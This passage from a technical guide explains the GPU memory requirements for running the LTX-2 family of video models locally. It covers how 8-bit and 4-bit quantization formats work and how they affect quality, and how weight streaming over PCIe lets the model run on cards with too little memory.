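This approach is impractical on a GeForce card even with much smaller files. Vonkaiser estimates that LTX-2.5 takes 32.5 GB with an 8-bit main network, a 4-bit text encoder and all other parts loaded. On an RTX 5090, that would leave less than 2 GB for activations. If the program loads one part at a time, the same files need about 21 GB plus activations during denoising, which leaves plenty of room on the card.

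The text encoder can also be too large for smaller cards. *LTX-2.5 ComfyUI Quants by DDB* reports a peak of 12.8 GB for a 4-bit text encoder running alone on an RTX 4090. That is too much for an 8 GB card and would fill a 12 GB one, so on those cards part of the encoder has to stay in system RAM.

### Settings that raise the peak

Resolution and length matter most, because they determine the number of tokens. In an example from NVIDIA's quick-start guide, a four-second clip at 720p and 24 frames per second took about 25 seconds on an RTX 5090 and fit within the card's 32 GB. An eight-second clip needed more memory than that, so ComfyUI started streaming weights, and the time rose to three minutes.

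This example also gives a rough idea of activation size. NVIDIA recommends the 8-bit checkpoint for this card. If it used that checkpoint in the test, about 7 GB remained for everything else. The four-second clip fit in that space, but a clip with nearly twice as many tokens did not, so the shorter clip probably needed between 4 and 7 GB.

LTX's *Hardware Guide for AI Video Models* (August 2026) scales memory by 2.25 from 720p to 1080p and by 4 from 1080p to 4K, which are the ratios of the pixel counts. These factors are about right for activations but too high for total memory, because the weights stay the same size. For example, with 21.5 GB of weights and 6 GB of activations at 720p, moving to 1080p would raise the total from 27.5 GB to 35 GB, not 62 GB.

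The same guide is wrong about how memory grows with clip length. LTX lists the valid frame counts (9, 17, 25 and so on up to 121) and writes that "each jump roughly doubles memory." Each jump adds only eight frames, or one position in time. Going from 113 frames to 121 raises the number of positions from 15 to 16, so the clip has 7% more tokens, and the weights don't change. If memory doubled each time, the 14 jumps from 9 frames to 121 would multiply it by 16,384.

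LTX's advice in the guide also doesn't fit the claim that each eight-frame jump doubles the memory needed. The guide suggests 33 to 49 frames for 16 GB cards and up to 97 for cards with 24 GB or more. Going from 49 to 97 frames takes six jumps, so if the claim were right, the longer clip would need 64 times as much memory. LTX may have meant that doubling the number of frames roughly doubles the activations, which is true.

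More steps mainly add time rather than memory. At each step, the program replaces the noisy latent with a cleaner one and can reuse the memory that held the last step's activations. Even if it kept the latents from all 40 steps, those for the workshop clip would total only about 144 MB. NVIDIA nonetheless lists steps among the settings that increase memory use, and LTX wrote in May that cutting 40 steps to between 20 and 30 lowers peak memory because the program has to hold fewer intermediate states. By August, LTX was describing the same reduction as a gain "on the compute side rather than memory."

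Several other settings have an effect:

- **Frame rate** matters because a higher rate puts more frames into the same number of seconds. A four-second clip needs 97 frames at 24 frames per second but only about 65 at 15, which cuts the video tokens by nearly a third.
- **Guidance** takes extra passes through the network. If the program runs them one after another, they add time but hardly any memory. If it runs them together, each pass needs its own activations.
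- **Reference footage** adds tokens of its own. LoRAs that make a clip follow the depth or poses in another video therefore need more memory than a plain prompt.

Pipelines that generate a small clip and then enlarge its latent need an upscaler of about 1 GB. With the full model, they also need a LoRA, which is 7.6 GB for LTX-2.3 and 8.9 GB for LTX-2.5. According to LTX's August guide, the checkpoint, upscaler and LoRA must all fit in the card's memory at once. For LTX-2.3 in 8 bits, they would total almost 38 GB, yet in the same guide LTX recommends this pipeline for the 24 GB RTX 4090. LTX had explained in May that the program can lower the requirement by unloading the first stage's model before it loads the upscaler.

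### Conflicting requirements

LTX's documentation sets the highest minimum, listing 32 GB for LTX-2.3 in May 2026 and for LTX-2.5 in August. In its May guide to running the model locally, LTX said the minimum was for the distilled model in 8 bits and gave the RTX 5090 as an example. The LTX-2.3 file sizes fit that explanation, since the 29.5 GB checkpoint leaves about 5 GB free on an RTX 5090, enough for a modest clip once the text encoder is no longer in the card's memory. LTX mentioned that people had used 24 GB cards but did not officially support them.

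The requirement for LTX Desktop, the company's own video editor, has changed more often. In May, LTX required at least 32 GB. In July, one of its help pages listed 16 GB as the minimum and recommended 32 GB, while another said only that 16 GB "may work" with the app's optimizations. By November, LTX required 24 GB for version 1.3.0, which uses LTX-2.5 by default. The app enforces this limit by showing a "coming soon" notice in place of local generation on cards with less memory.

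The August hardware guide lists lower requirements of 16 GB for previews and 24 to 32 GB for finished work. For 16 GB cards, LTX recommends the distilled LTX-2.3 with 8-bit weights. The main network alone is 23.5 GB in that format, so part of it has to stay in system RAM, which LTX doesn't mention in the guide. Runpod also gave 16 GB as the minimum for the distilled LTX-2.5 in August, but the official 8-bit and 4-bit versions of that model's network are both too large to fit in 16 GB.

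*LTX Video 2* (2026), a summary of about 44,500 Discord messages, says people can run the January model on cards as small as 8 GB if the computer has at least 64 GB of system RAM. It also lists a 16 GB RTX 4070 Ti Super that used compressed weights and streaming, and 720p clips on the 24 GB RTX 3090 and 4090. The list shows what people tried, not the most each card can do. For example, the RTX 5090 entry is a clip of 241 frames at 832 by 480 pixels, which has fewer tokens than the 121 frames at 720p listed for the RTX 4090.

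WanGP, a free program for people with little VRAM, has the lowest advertised memory requirement. Its developer, DeepBeepMeep, writes on the page with its LTX-2 files that 6 GB is enough "for certain models." WanGP runs many models besides LTX-2, so LTX-2 may not be one of them. In *LTX 2.5 is now on WanGP*, the user cocktailpeanut reports making a ten-second 480p clip in about three minutes on an A4500, a workstation card with 20 GB, but doesn't say how much memory it used.

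| Date in 2026 | Source | Version | VRAM | Software and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | NVIDIA | LTX-2 | settings for 8 GB and up | ComfyUI, with streaming when VRAM runs out |
| February | *LTX Video 2* | LTX-2 | 8 GB | ComfyUI, heavy streaming, at least 64 GB of system RAM |
| May | LTX | LTX-2.3 | 32 GB | LTX's own code, distilled model in 8 bits |
| July | LTX | LTX-2.3 | 16 GB, 32 GB recommended | LTX Desktop with memory optimizations |
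| August | LTX | LTX-2.3 | 16 GB for previews | distilled model in 8 bits, short clips, streaming not mentioned |
| August | LTX | LTX-2.5 | 32 GB | format and streaming not stated |
| November | LTX | LTX-2.5 | 24 GB, 32 GB recommended | LTX Desktop 1.3.0 |

LTX's official minimum of 32 GB suits someone who wants the whole main network on the card, with room for activations. The figures of 8 and 16 GB rely on streaming weights and making short clips. For cards with little VRAM, the LTX-2.5 model card suggests combining 8-bit weights with offloading to system RAM, so LTX's own code can stream weights too, but LTX hasn't lowered its minimum to match.

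### NVIDIA's recommended settings

NVIDIA's January 2026 guide is still the most practical starting point for ComfyUI users, although it was written for the first LTX-2. It recommends four-second clips at 24 frames per second with 20 steps on every card, at 720p for cards with 24 GB or more and 540p for cards with 8 to 16 GB. A 540p clip has about 58% as many tokens as a 720p one. The 8-bit checkpoint is the better choice for RTX 40 and newer cards.

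For people who still find generation too slow, NVIDIA suggests three changes in this order:

1. Shorten the clip to four seconds on cards with at least 16 GB, or three seconds on cards with at least 12 GB.
2. Lower the resolution to 720p with at least 16 GB, or 540p with at least 12 GB.
3. If the scene has little motion, reduce the frame rate to 15.

The two lists differ slightly. The first gives 540p for a 16 GB card, while the second gives 720p and leaves out 8 GB cards. On a 16 GB card, it makes sense to start at 540p and try 720p once that works.

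These settings are for drafts. NVIDIA found that LTX-2 usually looks best at 1080p and that scenes with a lot of motion improve at up to 50 frames per second. A four-second clip at 1080p and 50 frames per second would have more than four times as many tokens as the 720p setting, so NVIDIA advises users to refine the prompt at low settings and raise them for the final version.

### System RAM, disk space and software

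LTX requires 32 GB of system RAM for LTX-2.5 and recommends at least 64 GB. For cards with little memory, 64 GB is more realistic. One 8-bit set of LTX-2.5 files for ComfyUI, including the upscaler, totals 39.7 GB, according to *LTX-2.5 render subset*. An 8 GB card and 32 GB of system RAM provide 40 GB together, but Windows and other programs use some of that. The computer then has to use the page file, which is disk space used in place of RAM and is far slower. One user quoted in *LTX Video 2* relied on it heavily and still found LTX-2 faster than Wan 2.2.

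The minimum disk space is 100 GB, and LTX recommends an SSD with at least 200 GB. The distilled LTX-2.5 takes about 71 GB in BF16. Everything Lightricks published for that version totals about 299 GB, so downloading only the necessary files saves space. LTX Desktop can use 160 GB or more with its optional LoRAs. Keeping LTX-2.3 as well takes extra space, because the two versions need different main files.

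CUDA is NVIDIA's software for running general calculations on its GPUs. The LTX-2.3 documentation listed CUDA 11.8 or later, but LTX's guide from the same month called for version 13. LTX-2.5 requires CUDA 12.7 or later and version 3.12 of the Python programming language. These requirements mainly affect people who run LTX's code directly, because LTX Desktop sets up its own Python environment.

LTX Desktop runs on 64-bit Windows 10 and 11 and on Linux (Ubuntu 22.04 or later). As of July, it did not support local generation on AMD or Intel graphics cards. Macs could only use LTX's online service then, but version 1.3.0 can generate clips on Apple chips. On Macs, it needs 48 GB of memory for normal use and limits machines with 32 GB to five-second clips at 540p.

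### What each card can do

No published test covers all these cards under the same conditions, so the table combines file sizes, NVIDIA's settings and individual reports. The third column shows which versions of the LTX-2.5 main network fit entirely in VRAM, and how much space they leave for activations and everything else. NVIDIA's settings are for the January model, but they should be a reasonable starting point for LTX-2.5 because its main network is about the same size.

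| VRAM | Desktop cards | LTX-2.5 main network that fits | NVIDIA's settings for LTX-2 | What to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | RTX 5060, 4060, 3070 | none | 540p, 4 seconds | constant streaming; 64 GB of system RAM advisable |
| 12 GB | RTX 5070, 4070, some 3060 and 3080 | unofficial 4-bit, under 2 GB left | 540p, 3 to 4 seconds | streaming for nearly all clips |
| 16 GB | RTX 5080, 5070 Ti, 4080 | unofficial 4-bit, about 6 GB left | 540p, 4 seconds; 720p may work | short drafts; streaming with Lightricks' own files |
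| 24 GB | RTX 4090, 3090 | 8-bit, about 4 GB left | 720p, 4 seconds | smallest size that LTX Desktop 1.3.0 accepts; users have made 5-second 720p clips with LTX-2 |
| 32 GB | RTX 5090 | 8-bit, about 13 GB left | 720p, 4 seconds | meets LTX's official minimum; LTX-2 needed streaming for 8 seconds at 720p |

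## Storing and computing the model in 8-bit and 4-bit numbers

Quantization rounds a model's numbers so that they take fewer bits. This saves memory on any card, but it saves much time only on cards that can calculate in the smaller format, and it changes the clip to some degree. Lightricks' 4-bit version of the LTX-2.5 main network takes 18.7 GB. An unofficial 4-bit version takes 11.1 GB, so it fits on a 16 GB card. Both use NVIDIA's NVFP4 format, but Lightricks kept more of the weights in 16 bits.

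### How the formats represent a number

BF16, FP8 and NVFP4 store numbers in a form of scientific notation that uses powers of two instead of ten. One bit holds the sign. A few more hold the exponent, which selects a power of two, and the remaining bits hold a fraction that places the number between that power and the next.

- BF16 has 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits. It has 128 evenly spaced values between 1 and 2, and as many between 2 and 4, so rounding changes a number by at most 0.4%.
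- FP8, in its E4M3 variant, has 4 exponent bits and 3 fraction bits. With only 8 values per doubling, rounding can change a number by about 6%. The largest value is 448.
- NVFP4 has 2 exponent bits and 1 fraction bit. The only values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives.

Most weights in a neural network are small, often between −1 and 1. ComfyUI's *The Comfy guide to Quantization* explains that rounding them directly to FP8 would leave many of the available values unused. The software therefore first divides the weights by a scale, usually the largest weight in the matrix divided by 448, and later multiplies by the same scale to recover them.

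One scale for a whole matrix is too crude for NVFP4, because a single large weight would push most of the others to zero. According to NVIDIA's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference*, the format divides the weights into blocks of 16. Each block has its own scale, stored in FP8, and the whole matrix shares one 32-bit scale:

weight = 4-bit value × block scale × matrix scale

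A block of 16 weights takes 16 × 4 bits for the values and 8 bits for the scale. That is 72 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight. The matrix scale adds almost nothing, since it covers millions of weights. At 4.5 bits each, LTX-2's 19 billion weights would take 10.7 GB instead of 38 GB.

Suppose the largest weight in a matrix is 0.6, and the largest in one of its blocks is 0.3. The matrix scale is 0.6 ÷ (6 × 448), or about 0.000223, and the block scale is 224. Their product is 0.05, so the 4-bit value 6 stands for 0.3. To store a weight of 0.24, the software divides it by 0.05 and gets 4.8. The nearest 4-bit value is 4, which stands for 0.20. The table shows this and four other weights from the block, with FP8 for comparison.

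| Original weight | In NVFP4 | Error | In FP8 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | none | 0.30 | none |
| 0.24 | 0.20 | 17% | 0.2357 | 1.8% |
| −0.13 | −0.15 | 15% | −0.1286 | 1.1% |
| 0.07 | 0.075 | 7% | 0.0696 | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 100% | 0.01004 | 0.4% |

These errors affect a layer's output less than their size suggests, because each output adds up thousands of products and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The smallest weights also contribute little to the sum.

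An older 4-bit format, MXFP4, uses blocks of 32 weights and allows only powers of two as block scales. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* explains that an ideal scale between two powers of two therefore has to be rounded. In the example, the ideal scale of 0.05 falls between 0.03125 and 0.0625. With a scale of 0.0625, the block's largest weight would come out as 0.25 instead of 0.30.

### Storing in few bits and multiplying in few bits

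Most of LTX-2's weights belong to linear layers, which multiply a matrix of weights by the activations. If a program quantizes only the weights, the GPU has to convert them back to BF16 before multiplying. This saves VRAM, but the multiplication is as slow as before. To multiply in 4 bits, the GPU needs the activations in 4 bits as well. Researchers call this W4A4, for 4-bit weights and 4-bit activations.

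A file's label often doesn't make clear whether the model computes in 8-bit or 4-bit numbers or only stores its weights in them. In *FLUX.2 on the Spark*, a forum post about running an image model on a small NVIDIA computer, bilikaz found that most of the quantized files people shared were weight-only. They saved memory but gave little or no speedup.

Activations are harder to quantize than weights because they depend on the prompt and change at every denoising step. To set the scales, developers can run sample prompts beforehand and record how large the activations get in each layer (calibration), or the program can compute the scales during generation. *LTX 2.5 Diffusers NVFP4*, the 11.1 GB version, quantizes only the weights because its developer tried 4-bit activations and got "visibly grainy, distorted video". That was one person's experiment, and careful calibration might have given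 a better result.

*Comfy Kitchen*, the library of GPU routines that ComfyUI uses, also requires an RTX 40 card for FP8 and an RTX 50 card for NVFP4. A third format, INT8, stores whole numbers from −128 to 127. RTX cards have had hardware for it since the 20 series, according to *Krea 2 SVDQuant ComfyUI*, a quantized image model.

ComfyUI can run NVFP4 files on older cards by converting the weights first. DDB loaded a 4-bit LTX-2.5 network on an RTX 4090 and ran one of its quantized layers. Lightricks' own code requires an RTX 50 card or another GPU of the same generation for its 4-bit file.

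### What NVIDIA changed in ComfyUI

NVIDIA listed six changes to ComfyUI in its January 2026 developer post. The next section covers one of them, weight streaming. The other five concern kernels (the small programs a GPU runs for each operation) and the formats they work in.

The most important change lets linear layers run in NVFP4 on RTX 50 cards. NVIDIA measured three to four times as many calculations per second in these layers with NVFP4 as with 16-bit numbers. The speedup for generating a whole clip is smaller because other operations, such as comparing tokens with each other, still run at higher precision.

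NVIDIA sped up conversion to and from FP8 by fusing the steps of each conversion into one kernel. Before an 8-bit multiplication, the GPU has to scale and round the activations. If a separate kernel does each step, the GPU writes the results to VRAM and reads them back every time, which can take longer than the arithmetic. The fused kernel does both steps in a single pass. Fusing the reverse conversion helps RTX 30 cards.

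The fourth change, mixed precision, lets each layer of a model have its own format. The checkpoint lists the layers and their formats, and ComfyUI picks the right kernel for each. An incomplete list can cause errors. rockerBOO, in *ltx-2.5-nvfp4-convrot*, combined 8-bit and 4-bit layers of LTX-2.5 in one file. ComfyUI loaded the file but crashed at the first denoising node, because the 4-bit layers had no format markers and ComfyUI had treated their packed data as ordinary weights. Adding the markers fixed the crash.

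The last change fuses two small operations that LTX-2 and similar models repeat in every layer. RMS normalization rescales each token's numbers to a standard size, and RoPE encodes the token's position by rotating pairs of numbers. Both involve little arithmetic but read and write a lot of data. This change works in every number format, so it also benefits people who run the model in BF16.

### The CUDA 13 requirement

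Some users with an RTX 50 card found that 4-bit models ran slower than 8-bit ones. In January 2026, ComfyUI warned that its fast NVFP4 kernels work only if PyTorch, the open-source library it uses to run neural networks, is built for CUDA 13. With an older build, an NVFP4 model still works, but it can take up to twice as long as in FP8.

This probably still applies. *quant_ops.py*, the ComfyUI file that sets up the kernels, turns off the CUDA versions if PyTorch was built for a CUDA version older than 13. It also turns off a second set written in the Triton language, leaving only the slow general-purpose versions. The ready-made packages of *Comfy Kitchen* also require CUDA 13 and NVIDIA driver 580 or later.

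An installation can meet Lightricks' requirements and still be slow, because LTX-2.5 needs only CUDA 12.7. ComfyUI's startup log shows a warning if PyTorch is too old. The name of a suitable PyTorch build ends in "cu130" or a higher number.

The checkpoint can also limit the speedup from 4-bit numbers. After Aca233 complained about an image model in *The sampling acceleration from nvfp4 quantization in Krea2 is not significant*, ComfyUI's team said it might have uploaded a version that couldn't use the fast 4-bit multiplication. The replacement was only about 15% faster than FP8 on the developer's RTX 5090, because some layers lost too much quality in 4 bits.

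### Why the memory savings vary

NVIDIA advertises memory savings of 40% for 8-bit models and 60% for 4-bit ones. Going from 16 bits to 8 should save 50%, and going to 4.5 should save 72%. The advertised figures are lower because quantization shrinks only part of what is in memory:

total saving = share of memory that the program quantizes × saving on that share

FP8's overall memory saving of 40% implies that 80% of the memory held weights that shrank. NVFP4's 60% saving implies a share of 83%, so the two figures are consistent. TweakTown's *Upscale AI-generated videos to 4K from 720p with NVIDIA's RTX Video* illustrates the 60% saving with FLUX.1, an image model that went from 23 GB to 9 GB.

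NVIDIA reports in a developer post that the 8-bit version of LTX-2 uses only 30% less memory. Storing a number in 8 bits instead of 16 halves its size, so a 30% saving implies that about 60% of the original memory shrank. NVIDIA doesn't explain what it measured, but several parts of LTX-2 stay in 16 bits, including some layers of the main network and the video and audio decoders.

The results in the table depend on whether one compares file sizes, as in the first four rows, or memory use, as in the last two. *LTX-2-FP8* is an 8-bit conversion of LTX-2 by Unsloth, an AI software company. PyTorch measured peak memory on a B200, a data-center GPU, for a 121-frame clip at 768 by 512 pixels.

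| What is counted | BF16 | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 main network | 38 GB | 20.4 GB (−46%) | 14.5 GB (−62%) |
| LTX-2.3 complete checkpoint | 46.1 GB | 29.1 GB (−37%) | not listed |
| LTX-2.5 main network, Lightricks | 42.0 GB | 21.5 GB (−49%) | 18.7 GB (−55%) |
| LTX-2.5 main network, unofficial | 38.0 GB | not listed | 11.1 GB (−71%) |
| LTX-2 in memory, Unsloth | 55 GB | 37 GB (−33%) | not listed |
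| LTX-2 peak memory, PyTorch | 72.8 GB | 54.5 GB (−25%) | 45.7 GB (−37%) |

PyTorch's percentage savings are the lowest because its example quantized only the main network, and the other parts still took up their full space. Within the main network, it quantized nearly everything. The 4-bit version saved 27 GB, which at 11.5 bits saved per weight corresponds to about 18.8 billion of the 19 billion weights.

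### Which layers stay in 16 bits

The file sizes also give a rough idea of how many weights Lightricks left unquantized. If every weight in the 4-bit LTX-2 network is either NVFP4 or BF16, about 2.7 billion of the 19 billion weights are in BF16, and they take up more than a third of the file. On the same assumption, about 4.8 billion of the 21 billion weights in the official 4-bit LTX-2.5 are in BF16, and they take up about half the file.

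Each of the 48 blocks in LTX-2.5's network ends with feed-forward layers, which process tokens one at a time. RockerBOO inspected Lightricks' files and found that the 4-bit version stores the feed-forward layers of the last six blocks and the text connectors in BF16. These BF16 layers account for 56 of the 224 large feed-forward matrices. Lightricks doesn't seem to have documented this.

Lightricks also never quantizes the normalization layers, the layers that turn latents into tokens and back, or the small layers that adjust the network to the current noise level. There are many of these, but they take little space. vonkaiser's 8-bit version of LTX-2.5 quantizes 1,775 of the stored arrays and leaves 2,574 at their original precision, yet the file is half the size of the BF16 one.

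Keeping such layers in 16 bits therefore helps protect quality and takes little extra memory. In a PyTorch test on FLUX.1, leaving layers unquantized if they were small or likely to be sensitive raised memory use by only 0.08 GB, and the 4-bit images were somewhat closer to the originals.

Other developers have quantized LTX more aggressively. *Compress LTX-2.3 from 46GB → 13GB while maintaining most of the quality* offers a standard 4-bit version of about 21 GB and a smaller one of about 13 GB. The smaller version keeps the first and last blocks in BF16 and their neighbors in FP8. It has known problems with LoRAs, so its developer supplies special nodes for loading them.

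### Lightricks' quantized checkpoints

Lightricks released LTX-2 in both 8 and 4 bits, despite the conflicting lists in NVIDIA's CES posts. It has since changed which versions it quantizes, and how:

| Version | 8-bit | 4-bit (NVFP4) |
|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 | full model, FP8 | full model |
| LTX-2.3 | full and distilled models, FP8 | full model; distilled model "coming soon" |
| LTX-2.5 | full and distilled models, INT8, for ComfyUI only | distilled model |

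LTX-2.5 is the first version for which Lightricks lists a finished 4-bit file of the distilled model. Lightricks' own code can't load the INT8 files, but it has an option to convert the BF16 network to FP8 while loading it. This saves VRAM, but users still have to download the full 42 GB.

**Training the 4-bit LTX-2.3.** Most quantized checkpoints come from rounding a finished model. For LTX-2.3, Lightricks' *LTX-2.3 NVFP4 Model Card* mentions an extra stage called quantization-aware distillation. The original model acts as a teacher and the 4-bit model as its student. Both receive the same noisy latent x, noise level n and prompt c, and training adjusts the student's weights to bring its prediction closer to the teacher's:

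loss = average of ‖student(x, n, c) − teacher(x, n, c)‖²

The student can learn to compensate for rounding errors in one layer by changing the weights in another. Lightricks says this improves accuracy, but the model card gives no scores.

Wu, Min and colleagues (2026) tested the method on Alibaba's Wan 2.1 in *JetDiffusion*. It restored the quality of the 4-bit model's clips, but as training went on, the clips' layout and details moved further from those of the original model. Matching the teacher layer by layer kept the clips closer to the originals, though they looked somewhat worse when judged on their own. If LTX-2.3 behaves the same way, its 4-bit version could make good clips that differ from the BF16 version's, which would matter to someone who chooses a shot in 4 bits and then renders it again in BF16.

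**Rotating the 8-bit LTX-2.5.** INT8 values are evenly spaced, while FP8 values are closer together near zero. If the largest weight in a matrix is 0.6, INT8 stores 0.24 with an error of 0.4%, compared with 1.8% for FP8. But INT8 stores 0.01 with an error of 5.5%, and a single unusually large weight in the matrix would make the spacing wider.

Lightricks' INT8 files handle such outliers with a technique called ConvRot, which mixes groups of numbers before rounding them. For example, it can turn the four numbers 8, 1, −1 and 0 into 4, 3, 5 and 4. The largest is now 5 instead of 8, so the rounding steps can be finer. The mixing is a rotation, so if the program applies it to both weights and activations, their product stays the same apart from rounding. RTX 30 cards have hardware for INT8 but not FP8, so these files could also let them do the multiplications in 8 bits.

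### How much quality is lost

Unsloth measured how 8-bit numbers change LTX-2's output. It generated clips from the same starting noise, first in BF16 and then with both weights and activations in 8 bits, and compared the first frames using LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look. Identical pictures score 0. The average score was 0.24 for INT8 and 0.26 for FP8.

PyTorch considers images with an LPIPS score of 0.1 nearly indistinguishable, but it used a different version of LPIPS, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. In its test of image models, FLUX.1 scored 0.11 in 8 bits and 0.44 in NVFP4, and Qwen-Image scored 0.34 and 0.41. PyTorch showed sample LTX-2 clips in each format but left scoring them for a later study.

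A higher LPIPS score doesn't necessarily mean a worse clip. Diffusion models build on their own output at every step, so a small rounding error early on can lead to a different but equally good picture. *PulseQuant* (Wang, Ge et al., 2026) studied this in Wan 2.1 by quantizing one block of the network at a single denoising step and running everything else at full precision, for 80 combinations of block and step. The size of the error right after the block had almost no correlation with the final error (−0.08). The error four steps later was a much better guide to which blocks did the most damage (0.70).

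Wang and colleagues used this result to choose better 4-bit values without retraining the model. They used VBench, a set of automatic tests for video, to compare their method with several others, including ViDiT-Q (2024). In the table, weights and activations are both in 4 bits except in the BF16 rows. "Motion" is the percentage of clips with substantial movement.

| Model | Version | Image quality | Aesthetic quality | Motion |
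|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1-14B | BF16 | 67.1 | 67.1 | 66.7 |
| Wan 2.1-14B | ViDiT-Q | 59.4 | 58.4 | 30.6 |
| Wan 2.1-14B | PulseQuant | 66.9 | 67.5 | 55.6 |
| MiniMax H3 | BF16 | 68.6 | 65.4 | 75.0 |
| MiniMax H3 | ViDiT-Q | 59.9 | 53.9 | 43.1 |
| MiniMax H3 | PulseQuant | 66.8 | 65.4 | 70.8 |

The choice of method matters more than the number of bits. With the better method, individual frames look about as good as in BF16, but fewer clips contain much movement, which could be easy to miss when judging a 4-bit model by still frames. The quality tests simulated 4-bit arithmetic with a different set of values from NVFP4's, so LTX-2's 4-bit checkpoints could do better or worse.

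Earlier work found similar results. *S²Q-VDiT* (2025) kept 95% of the original model's performance with 4-bit weights and activations, while competing methods caused large drops in quality. *6Bit-Diffusion* (2026) avoids some of the loss by switching formats during generation, using INT8 for layers whose activations change a lot between steps and NVFP4 for stable ones. This requires software that can choose each layer's format during generation, whereas LTX's files fix it in advance.

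VBench scores can make quantized models look better than they are. *S²Q-VDiT* notes that badly damaged models can get very high scores for keeping the subject and background consistent. *Q-ARVD* (2026) found that VBench distinguished poorly between quantized models, and relied mainly on direct comparisons with the original model's clips. In *JetDiffusion*, a 4-bit version of the small Wan 2.1 that finishes in three steps scored 82.7, higher than the BF16 original's 79.7. Quantization can't explain that improvement, since an 8-bit version similarly trained to finish in few steps also beat the original, with 82.3. A 4-bit version without the layer-by-layer preparation scored 81.7. This suggests that 4-bit numbers lower the score slightly and that extra training can recover the loss.

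None of these papers tested LTX, and their scores cover only the picture. LTX-2 also generates speech and has to keep it in sync with the lips, and rounding could affect those differently. The 8-bit LTX-2.5 network fits on a card with 24 GB or more, at least for short clips, so owners of those cards can avoid this uncertainty. The 4-bit files make the most sense on 16 GB RTX 50 cards. Owners can test them by generating a clip in 8 bits and again in 4 bits, using the same prompt and seed (the number that determines the starting noise), then comparing the movement and dialogue as well as the individual frames.

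## Running a model larger than the card's memory

The 8-bit main network of LTX-2.5 takes 21.5 GB, more than a 16 GB card can hold. If a clip also needs 6 GB for activations, the card has room for about 11 GB of weights, and the other 10 GB have to stay in system RAM. Weight streaming copies those weights to the card during every pass through the network and discards the copies after use. This slows generation but doesn't reduce picture quality, because the weights' values don't change.

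### Copying one block while computing another

The network's 48 blocks run one after another. In 8 bits each takes about 0.45 GB, so the card in this example can keep 25 blocks and has to stream the other 23. A pass runs quickly through the blocks on the card and then continues like this:

1. While the GPU computes block 25, it copies block 26 from system RAM into a buffer.
2. While it computes block 26, it copies block 27 into a second buffer.
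3. Once block 26 is finished, its buffer is free for block 28, and so on to block 48.

The GPU can copy weights from system RAM while it computes because it has separate hardware for copying. ComfyUI's developers call this asynchronous offloading. Without it, the GPU would have to wait for each streamed block to arrive. The weights don't need to be copied back to system RAM, since they don't change during generation and the originals are still there.

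Weights copy to the card faster from pinned memory, which is system RAM that the operating system won't move or swap to disk. The GPU can't read ordinary memory directly, because its contents may be moved or swapped out. As NVIDIA explains, the driver first copies the data to a pinned area and sends it to the card from there. Keeping the weights in pinned memory from the start avoids the extra copy.

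Two small tests on different computers allow a rough comparison of transfer speeds from ordinary and pinned memory. *Accelerating data transfer with CUDA devices using pinned memory* reports 17.1 GB per second from ordinary memory to an RTX 4080 over PCIe 4.0. In *Question about PCI-E transfer throughput*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a test program copied 2.1 GB from pinned memory in 0.078 seconds, or about 27 GB per second. Other programs can't use the pinned memory, and pinning too much can slow down the whole computer.

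ComfyUI turned on both features for all NVIDIA cards in December 2025. It reported that they made denoising 10 to 50% faster than streaming without them, depending on the hardware and the model. A model that fits on the card gains almost nothing. The test cards were an RTX 3070 with 8 GB, an RTX 4070 Ti with 12 GB and an RTX 5070 Ti with 16 GB, all in a PCIe 4.0 slot with 16 lanes (the parallel connections between the card and the motherboard). The gains were smaller with only 8 lanes.

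### When computing hides the copying

The table shows how long the 10 GB from the example would take to transfer. The 16-lane speeds come from TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 PCI Express Scaling*, and the 8-lane speeds are half of those. The last two columns give the times for the distilled model's 8 passes and the full model's 60.

| Link | Maximum speed | One pass | 8 passes | 60 passes |
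|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe 5.0, 16 lanes | 64 GB/s | 0.16 s | 1.3 s | 9 s |
| PCIe 5.0, 8 lanes | 32 GB/s | 0.31 s | 2.5 s | 19 s |
| PCIe 4.0, 16 lanes | 32 GB/s | 0.31 s | 2.5 s | 19 s |
| PCIe 4.0, 8 lanes | 16 GB/s | 0.63 s | 5 s | 38 s |

Real copies are somewhat slower. At 27 GB per second, for example, 10 GB takes 0.37 seconds. The last row applies to an RTX 5060, which has 8 lanes, in an older motherboard that limits it to PCIe 4.0. Putting an RTX 30 or 40 card in a PCIe 5.0 slot doesn't speed up copies, because the card only supports PCIe 4.0.

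These times add to the total only if the GPU has to wait. With perfect overlap:

time per pass = the longer of (computing time) and (GB streamed ÷ link speed)

NVIDIA's RTX 5090 made a four-second 720p clip with the first LTX-2 in about 25 seconds, or at most 0.42 seconds for each of the 60 passes. In 0.42 seconds, even PCIe 4.0 can copy 10 GB of weights while the card computes. Slower cards take longer per pass, which leaves more time for copying. Larger clips also leave more time, because computation grows with the number of tokens while the weights stay the same size. But larger clips need more memory for activations, so fewer blocks fit on the card.

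The formula also helps explain why ComfyUI saw smaller gains with 8 lanes. Overlap saves at most half the time, when computing and copying take equally long, and only a quarter when copying takes three times as long as computing. ComfyUI expects larger gains on PCIe 5.0, but that should be true only where copying is still slower than computing.

Copying and computation don't overlap perfectly if the program copies only one block ahead. The link is then idle while the GPU computes the blocks already on the card, and each streamed block has to be copied in the time the GPU takes to compute the previous one. At 0.42 seconds per pass, a block takes about 9 milliseconds to compute. Copying one takes 7 milliseconds on PCIe 5.0 but 14 on PCIe 4.0, so each of the 23 streamed blocks would add 5 milliseconds on the older link, or about 7 seconds in total over 60 passes.

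### Why NVIDIA's eight-second clip took three minutes

Streaming slowed NVIDIA's eight-second example much more. That clip took three minutes on the same RTX 5090, while two separate four-second clips would have taken a total of 50 seconds.

Part of the increase comes from the extra computation a longer clip needs. At 24 frames per second, the clips have 97 and 193 frames, or 13 and 25 positions in time, so the longer one has 1.92 times as many tokens. It would take 48 seconds if all the work grew in proportion to the number of tokens, and 92 seconds if all of it grew with the square of that number, as self-attention does. Computation therefore accounts for between 48 and 92 of the 180 seconds.

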